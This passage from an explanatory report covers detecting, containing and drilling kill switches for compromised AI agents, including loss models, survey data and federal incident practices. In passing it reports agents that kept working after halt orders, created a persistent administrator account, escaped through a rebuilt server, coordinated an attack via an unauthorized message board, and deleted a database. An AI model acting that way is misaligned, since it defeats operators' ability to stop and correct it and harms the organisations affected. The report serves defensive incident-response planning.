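| Data held only on the company's premises | 217 | $4.01 million |
| Mistake by an employee | 213 | $3.62 million |

An attack through a supplier may cost more because it takes longer to find. Or a separate factor, such as the number of organizations involved, may make it both harder to find and more expensive. In that case, finding it sooner would save less than you would expect from the averages.

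Better security could also produce both shorter breaches and lower costs. In the 2025 edition, organizations that made extensive use of AI and automation for security had breaches that were 80 days shorter and cost $1.9 million less. These organizations may also have stored less sensitive data or encrypted more of it, which would lower their costs even if they responded no faster.

Differences between countries can hide the relationship between time and cost. Breaches in India lasted an average of 263 days in 2025, 22 days longer than the global mean, but cost an average of $2.51 million, little more than half the global figure (Security Today, *India records highest average cost of a data breach*, 2025). In Canada, breaches were shorter than the global mean, at 205 days, but their average cost was a record CA$7.11 million (IBM, 2026).

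More damage can also lengthen the time to contain, since a breach that reaches more systems takes longer to investigate and repair. IBM also includes forensic work and crisis management in its cost total, so a longer investigation raises the total even if the thief left months ago. This explains part of the relationship between time and cost.

IBM acknowledges that it left some variables out of its analysis and can't tell how much they would explain. Its averages over time also fit poorly with a simple link between speed and cost. From 2021 to 2024, the mean time to identify and contain a breach fell 10%, from 287 days to 258, while the average cost rose 15%, from $4.24 million to $4.88 million. Faster response may still have saved money if other costs were rising, but the averages can't show how much.

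The comparison is also of little use for estimating the value of the minutes that a kill switch might save. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) restates the average breach cost as $1,100 an hour, without showing the calculation. Spreading $4.99 million over 247 days gives about $840 an hour. At $1,100 an hour, containing a theft in 5 minutes instead of 60 would save about $1,000. But if the thief were sending false payments at $1,000 a minute, it would save $55,000.

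### Two ways losses can grow

The value of faster containment depends on how the loss grows after the first misuse. The simplest possibility is a steady loss. If a thief takes a dollars a minute for T minutes, the loss is

aT

Halving the time halves the loss. The accounts-payable agent comes close to this model if the thief sends small payments at a constant rate.

Other losses happen mostly at the start. Suppose the thief is copying a supplier register of limited size and takes the most valuable records first. One way to model this is

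L(1 − e^(−T/k))

L is the most the company can lose, and k sets how quickly the loss approaches that limit. Each second, the thief takes the same fraction of the remaining value. When T equals k, the company has lost about 63% of L.

The table compares a steady loss of $1,000 a minute with a front-loaded loss that has a limit of $60,000 and a k of 30 seconds.

| Time from first misuse to containment | Steady loss | Front-loaded loss |
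|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 30 minutes | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 minutes | $5,000 | $59,997 |
| 30 seconds | $500 | $37,927 |
| 5 seconds | $83 | $9,211 |

Cutting time to contain from 60 minutes to 5 saves $55,000 in the steady case and less than $3 in the front-loaded one. If containment takes 30 seconds, 63% of the front-loaded loss still occurs. To prevent half of that loss, the company would have to contain the theft within about 21 seconds (k × ln 2) of the first misuse, including the time needed to notice it. A switch that takes 35 seconds to work could not prevent half the loss, even if the alarm went off immediately.

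In such a case, the company would do better to reduce L by giving the agent access to fewer records, or to increase k by limiting how fast the register releases them. If a limit raised k from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, containing the agent in five minutes would keep the loss to about 15%, whereas without the limit it would prevent almost none of the loss.

A loss can also happen in a single step, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Or it can accelerate if each stolen credential leads to others. The thief may then do more harm in the second hour than in the first, in which case halving the time to contain would prevent more than half of the loss.

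The damage from a 10-minute delay in containment depends on when the delay occurs. Palo Alto Networks calls such a delay "catastrophic" when an intruder can remove data within 72 minutes. If the intruder removes all the data at minute 72, containing the intrusion at minute 75 instead of minute 65 would allow the theft, but containing it at minute 50 instead of minute 40 would not change the amount stolen.

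### Improving the number without reducing the harm

A team with a target for mean time to contain can meet it by starting the clock late. At the invented company, containment came at 11:00, 40 minutes after the 10:20 alert. If the staff counted instead from an incident record opened at 10:50, after they had confirmed the theft, they would report 10 minutes. They would also have an incentive to spend longer confirming the next suspected theft.

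Closing the record early has the same effect. If the staff counted the agent as contained when its process ended at 10:22, they would report a time to contain of two minutes.

A team can also reach the target by stopping agents at the slightest suspicion. The containment times would then be accurate and very short, but they would not reflect the work lost to false alarms.

Staff can also act too slowly. Palo Alto Networks describes "isolation hesitation", in which analysts delay isolating a machine because doing so would stop someone's work. In its example, isolating a developer's computer costs $100,000 an hour. A target for containment time may help overcome that hesitation, but it is much safer where staff can choose a reversible restriction that causes little disruption instead of a shutdown.

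### What to report alongside containment time

The most useful measure to report alongside time to contain is the harm done before containment, such as the money sent or the records copied. Suppose the thief at the invented company sent $1,000 a minute from 10:15 to 11:00. Of the $45,000 lost, $5,000 went before the alert, $2,000 between the alert and the stop order, and $38,000 after the order, so a faster switch would have prevented most of the loss. If the thief had instead sent $40,000 in the first minute, neither better detection nor a faster switch would have helped much, and a limit on payments would have helped most.

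Lost money is easier to count than other kinds of harm. A log may show that a thief read 5,000 supplier records, but not what the thief will do with them, and in a count of actions, deleting a database would count as one. Many companies also lack the records needed to measure harm. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 46% could not easily produce a full account of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days.

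The share of access paths closed shows whether responders are making progress before containment is complete. The thief in the example has four paths: a refresh token and three access tokens. If the company closes all but the payment token within half a minute, it has closed 75% of them, but it can still lose money through the remaining one. The company should name the open paths next to the percentage. The figure also omits any path nobody knows about, such as a credential the thief created. In the same survey, 47% of organizations could not reliably list all the agents they run.

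Counting false stops discourages needless shutdowns, but the count alone can be misleading because a false restriction does far less harm than a false shutdown. The company should report how much harm the false stops did. It should also report any thefts it missed, because a team that never stopped anything would have no false stops.

Time to restore measures how long the business went without the agent. Tracking it encourages staff to keep the restriction narrow and to clear false alarms quickly. After a real theft, it can also lead them to bring the agent back before they have closed the leak. In July 2026, OpenAI had a rebuilt server running within hours, and agents got out through it two days later. A company that tracks time to restore should also count how often the same access is misused again.

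### How fast companies say they can revoke an agent's access

Surveys disagree widely about how prepared companies are. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, reported in *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (November 9, 2026) that only 6% of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, and that 58% had already needed to revoke an agent's access during a live incident.

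*Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a report by the identity software vendor Okta, gives more favorable results. Of 306 security executives in six countries, 26% said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 55% within hours. The survey SecureWorld describes, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for the security vendor Cequence, asked about detection as well as containment.

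| Survey | Fastest group | Slower groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 6% can revoke access within an hour | Not given |
| Okta | 26% can revoke access within minutes | 55% within hours; 5% cannot identify or stop a rogue agent |
| EMA for Cequence | 32% can automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 55% need hours and manual steps; 8% would catch it only at a scheduled review; 4% only after measurable harm |

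Chance can't explain the difference between Gravitee's 6% and Okta's 26%. If both surveys had drawn random samples, their margins of error would be about 2 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were worded and who answered them. Okta surveyed people responsible for security, who may know their revocation procedures better than other technology leaders, or may be more inclined to defend them.

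Okta also reports that half the companies with "advanced" controls can revoke access within minutes. This is weak evidence that Okta's recommended controls work, because the companies rated themselves and Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time access controls.

All these figures are leaders' own estimates, which can be far too optimistic. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they limited each agent's access to its task. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten IT leaders in that survey said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes.

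## How do tabletop exercises test a kill switch?

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which a team works through an invented incident without touching live systems. It might reveal that nobody knows who may restrict an agent, or that the only phone number for the payment firm is out of date. But to measure how fast a service stops accepting a stolen token, a company needs a live drill, in which someone gives the stop order to a running system.

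### Roles, scenario and review

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual method. A facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, participants explain what they would do under the company's existing plan, and a data collector records their answers. A session lasts two to eight hours. Senior managers and operational staff first hold separate exercises, because their responsibilities differ, and then a joint one. The joint session matters most for a kill switch, because an engineer may have to ask a manager for permission while a thief is sending payments.

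CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) advises choosing players with the authority to speak for their organizations. The people who write the scenario should not play, and the planning team can include important suppliers. The invented company could therefore ask the payment firm for two people, one to help write the scenario and one to play.

The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues warn that participants given a long, detailed one often spend more time dissecting it than discussing their response. The facilitator then adds information in stages through what CISA calls situation updates. Planners can give each update a time, a recipient and an expected action, so that the data collector can compare participants' answers with that action.

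Immediately after the exercise, the facilitator asks the participants what went well and which parts of the plan need changing. The company then writes a report that lists an owner and a deadline for each correction. On CISA's timetable, it may not finish this report until eight weeks after the exercise, so it should make simple corrections, such as replacing a wrong phone number in the emergency plan, on the day of the exercise.

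The investment firm In-Q-Tel runs much shorter exercises, 60-minute role-play sessions about AI failures, which Brennen (2026) describes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*. She also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. For the accounts-payable agent, that plan would describe restricted mode, and the tabletop would test whether staff can carry it out.

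### Discussion, simulation and live drill

A functional exercise comes between a tabletop and a live drill. Staff perform their duties in a simulated environment, usually in real time or close to it. For example, they might call the payment firm's emergency line, with someone playing the firm's duty officer.

| Method | What staff do | What happens to real credentials | What the company can time |
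|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss their decisions | Nothing | Nothing useful |
| Functional exercise | Carry out their duties in a simulation | Usually nothing | How long people take to reach each other and decide |
| Live drill | Give a stop order to a running system | Services receive a real revocation | How long the services take to enforce the order |

Organizations use different names for these exercises. Grance and colleagues use "test" for an event that checks systems against measurable results, which is their closest term to a live drill. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one specific function in a single organization. A company commissioning a "drill" should therefore ask whether anyone will revoke a real credential.

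### A stolen token in six updates

Suppose the invented company holds a tabletop exercise about a theft on a weekday morning. The accounts-payable agent received new 60-minute access tokens at 08:50 and wrote them to a log file, where the company had also planted a fake payment token. The players don't hear until 09:20 that the purchasing department shares a second agent, which checks suppliers' tax numbers.

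| Update | Decision | Person responsible | Evidence needed | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00: Somebody uses the canary credential | Restrict the agent or investigate first | Engineer on duty, unless an automatic rule decides | Source of the request, and which real credentials were in the same file | No agreed threshold for acting |
| 09:02: Restriction begins | Whom to tell, and whether to isolate the agent | Engineer on duty | A refusal from each service | Staff treat the order as proof of containment |
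| 09:05: The payment service still accepts the token | Ask the firm to disable the account, withdraw the signing key or wait | Head of security | Token's expiry time, recent payments and the payment queue | No emergency contact at the firm |
| 09:10: Finance reports blocked payments | Which payments to send by hand | Head of finance | Due dates, and bank details from an independent record | No manual procedure |
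| 09:20: Staff find the second agent and its token | Restrict it fully or remove only its authority from accounts payable | Head of security, after consulting purchasing | Records of who issued the token, and the second agent's recent actions | Incomplete list of agents |
| 09:40: A manager asks for access to be restored | Refuse, restore in part or restore in full | Head of security | Proof that the leak is closed and the old credentials no longer work | Seniority overrides the restoration rules |

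At 09:00, the best answer is to restrict the agent, because restriction does little harm and is easy to reverse. An engineer who wants to read the logs first may have a good reason, since a legitimate agent used a canary credential in one of Ghifiardi's tests. If the engineer and the head of security answer differently, the company has found a disagreement that would otherwise have come up during a real theft.

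The players may relax after the 09:02 update, so the facilitator should ask them how they know the restriction worked, and shouldn't accept the control panel's display as proof.

At 09:05, the payment token has 45 minutes left before it expires. If the thief sends $1,000 a minute, waiting could cost another $45,000. Getting the payment firm to disable the account by 09:15 would limit the further loss to $10,000. Withdrawing the signing key might be faster, but it would also stop agents unconnected to the theft. The players can compare these choices only if someone knows how long the firm takes to act and which agents depend on the key.

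When the finance staff complain at 09:10, players could miss a risk. In restricted mode, the agent can still draft payments for staff to send, but the thief may already have changed a supplier's bank details in the register. An employee who sends the morning's drafts without checking them could pay the thief. The head of finance should therefore choose the urgent payments and have someone compare their account numbers with a record that no one can change using the agent's tokens.

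The second agent tests the company's records. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, recommends listing an AI system's non-human identities in advance, including service accounts, keys and delegated tokens. He also recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking production and what could happen if they do nothing. With a list of identities, the players could have found the second agent at 09:00. The facilitator should ask why they took 20 minutes to find it, and whether purchasing can work without it.

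The manager asks to restore the agent's access ten minutes before the payment token expires at 09:50. Unless someone has persuaded the firm to disable the account, the thief can still send payments, and the agent would return to work during a theft. Even after 09:50, the players would need to know whether the thief copied the refresh token. The manager may have authority over the payments, but that doesn't include the authority to decide that the theft is over.

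A second session could use the same updates with a different cause. For example, the facilitator could reveal at 09:20 that the agent itself used the canary by mistake, and see whether the staff can agree on restoring its permissions. SANS, which sells security training, suggests a harder variation with two or more serious incidents in the same week, which would show whether the plan depends on one person who can't handle them all.

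### What the players can't know

The players learn at 09:05 that the payment service still accepts the token, but only because somebody wrote that into the scenario. If the real supplier register has the same fault and nobody knows about it, the exercise won't find it, because the discussion depends on what the players know and what the planners thought to include.

Tabletop exercises test authority best. The players must name someone who can restrict the agent and someone who can refuse the manager, so any disagreement is obvious. The exercises also test contacts and inventories if the facilitator asks to see the phone number or the list instead of accepting an assurance that it exists. Choosing which payments to send first shows whether finance and security have the same priorities.

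The times in the scenario don't measure how long players take to decide. CISA's handbook says players should reach decisions "without time pressure", so they might discuss the 09:05 update for half an hour. Even a one-minute decision would be little evidence of how quickly people would respond to a real theft, because everyone needed for the decision is already in the room and nobody has to notice an alert or wake up.

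Tabletop exercises should test speed separately because an agent can act faster than a team can meet. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. A tabletop should therefore examine the rules for automatic restriction as well as the decisions people make afterward.

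### Measuring enforcement in a live drill

To measure how long a stop order takes, the company needs a credential that it can safely treat as stolen. A drill for the accounts-payable agent could run as follows:

1. An engineer creates a test agent with its own access and refresh tokens. They have the same lifetimes and pass through the same checks as the real agent's, but the test agent can pay only an account that the company owns.
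2. The engineer copies the tokens to a computer outside the company's network, which plays the thief. A second, valid set of tokens serves as a comparison.
3. A program on that computer sends a request to every service every five seconds with each set of tokens.
4. The engineer on duty gives the stop order through the normal controls, and the program records the time.
5. The program continues past the longest cache time and the token's expiry, recording the last accepted request at each service. It also tries to renew access with the test refresh token.
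6. Staff check whether any payment accepted before the cutoff leaves the queue afterward.
7. The company restores the test agent with new credentials, confirms that it can work again and tries the old ones once more.

The requests must include both reads and payments, because a service may check a token more strictly for one than for the other. If the test sends one cent to the company's own account every five seconds, the payments total $7.20 an hour before fees.

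Suppose the company has connected the payment service to its revocation records and expects, from the earlier enforcement-time formula, that all access will end within 31 seconds. The drill gives these results:

| Service | First refusal after the order | Last accepted request after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | 5 seconds | None |
| Document store | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Payment service | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 50 seconds |

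The payment service runs on several servers, and one of them still has an old cache setting, so it accepts some requests for almost four minutes. A company that stopped the drill at the first refusal would miss this and might conclude that the switch met its target. Even the time of the last accepted request is only a minimum for the time to contain, because the program's later requests may have gone to other servers. Sending several requests at a time makes it more likely that each server receives one.

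One successful drill is weak evidence that the switch will always be fast. If n drills all finish within the limit, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least

0.05^(1/n)

Ten successes support a rate of at least 74%, and 59 support a rate of at least 95%. An automated drill run every night could reach 59 in about two months. The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real conditions, so they should run at different hours and levels of traffic. The count also has to restart after a change to the tokens or services, because earlier successes don't test the new setup.

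A drill can interrupt real work, so Grance and colleagues call senior management's agreement essential. They suggest that a company unsure of the outcome run the drill on a copy of its systems first. They also suggest combining tests with routine operations. For example, when the company next replaces the agent's credentials, it could measure how long the old ones keep working. SANS asks how long it would take to replace every credential and when a team last did so "for real rather than on paper".

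The procedure above measures enforcement alone. To time the staff's response as well, the company could use the canary credential without warning and record when someone acknowledges the alarm and when someone gives the order. SANS asks whether anyone would receive a page within an hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. An unannounced drill at that hour would test this, although a few people must know about it so that they can end it in a real emergency. Staff should not dismiss other alarms as part of the drill, because a real thief could be active at the same time.

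### The October 2026 federal practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which describes ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document mainly addresses organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

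The central term is an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An invoice agent that signs a contract without being told to could fit this definition. The definition excludes an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker, and a thief who uses a copied token on another computer.

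The advice on shutdown is still useful after a theft. According to National Law Review, the document calls for automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agents accessed. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitoring systems that fail or are tampered with. For the accounts-payable agent, this would mean deciding in advance what happens if the monitoring system stops reporting.

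The agencies recommend drills, among other preparations. They also want operators to have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but advise using AI only where an action outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems. The restriction is sensible after the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of offensive skills.

Restarting the agent requires more evidence than a quiet period. Operators should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. After a credential theft, the equivalent test is to resend the thief's requests with the old token and confirm that every service refuses them. Senior leaders then have to be satisfied with the remaining risk.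 In the tabletop, these requirements give the head of security a good answer to the 09:40 request.

Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the document neglects companies that use agents or are harmed by someone else's. Its monitoring advice covers four layers (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but leaves out identities, OAuth permissions and tokens for connecting to services. This gap is serious for the accounts-payable agent, because a thief with its token may never touch the company's machines. The document does recommend revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that it also refers to the NIST and CISA guide on protecting tokens.

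Other guidance may cover deployed agents more directly. Participants in the May workshop said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several services, and that credential revocation needs more attention, ExecutiveGov reports. NIST is considering adding a part to its general incident response guide to cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to MeriTalk, but has set no deadline. Law firm writers in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to use the October practices as a benchmark anyway, although the practices are voluntary and give an ordinary business no new legal duty.

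### The case for stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, argues that organizations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. It proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that an agent told to stop has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. It says the drill should include agents working as a team.

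The proposal rightly includes a test of whether the agent loses access, as well as whether it obeys a halt message. The models in Munirathinam's experiment usually kept working after such a message, and even an agent that stops may leave behind a valid token and a queued payment.

The article cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to test agents in teams. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack after communicating through an unauthorized message board. This shows that agents can do things together that tests of single agents may miss, but not that they refused to stop when ordered. The cleanup at OpenAI is better evidence for the proposal, because an administrator account an agent had created still existed hours after responders began stopping the runs. Responders would have missed that account in a drill that covered only the agents' processes.

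For the invented company, a team drill would start both agents on a shared job and then order the accounts payable agent to stop. The test program would check whether the second agent finishes the job, starts a new copy of the stopped agent or passes it a token. It should also check that the second agent can still work for purchasing, because otherwise a switch could pass the drill by shutting down everything.

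A company can't test whether the payment service honors a revocation without first giving some credential access to that service. Requiring a successful drill before an agent gets any access is therefore too strict if taken literally. The company can instead start with a test credential and limited permissions, and let the agent send payments only after the agent and every connected service pass.

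A drill can't make anyone sure that a kill switch will work. A drill before OpenAI's September training run might have found the fault in the run's automatic stop, but only if the fault already existed and the drill used the same mechanism. Drills are most valuable for agents that can cause large losses quickly. An agent that only reads public documents may not be worth testing every night.

### Do exercises improve real responses?

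Praise from participants is weak evidence that tabletop exercises speed up containment. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises with industry, the second of which tested a draft guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. In a press release, CISA quotes a Microsoft participant who says that such exercises encourage learning and will help strengthen resilience. The participant may be right, but the quote is an opinion about future benefits, not a comparison of how quickly teams contained real incidents.

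Companies that hold exercises may also have more staff and better records than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would have the same problem as IBM's figures on fast and slow breaches. A better study would assign some teams at random to hold a tabletop exercise, then give all the teams the same unannounced functional exercise a few months later. Researchers could compare how long the teams in each group took to order the restriction, and how often they overlooked the second agent or restored access too early. The later exercise should use a different scenario, because a team that has rehearsed one set of updates may remember the answers.

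A single company has too few thefts to measure how exercises affect its real responses, but it can compare expected response times with actual ones. Before a live drill, each participant could write down how long they expect each service to take to cut off the agent. If the head of security writes "seconds" and the payment service takes 50 minutes, the drill has corrected a mistake that a tabletop exercise would not have revealed. The company can then fix the service and repeat the drill to see whether the time falls.

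It can also count how many weaknesses from the last exercise are still there at the next one, which shows whether anyone acted on the findings. A tabletop that finds five problems has done little for the company if all five are still there a year later, even if participants called it useful in a satisfaction survey.
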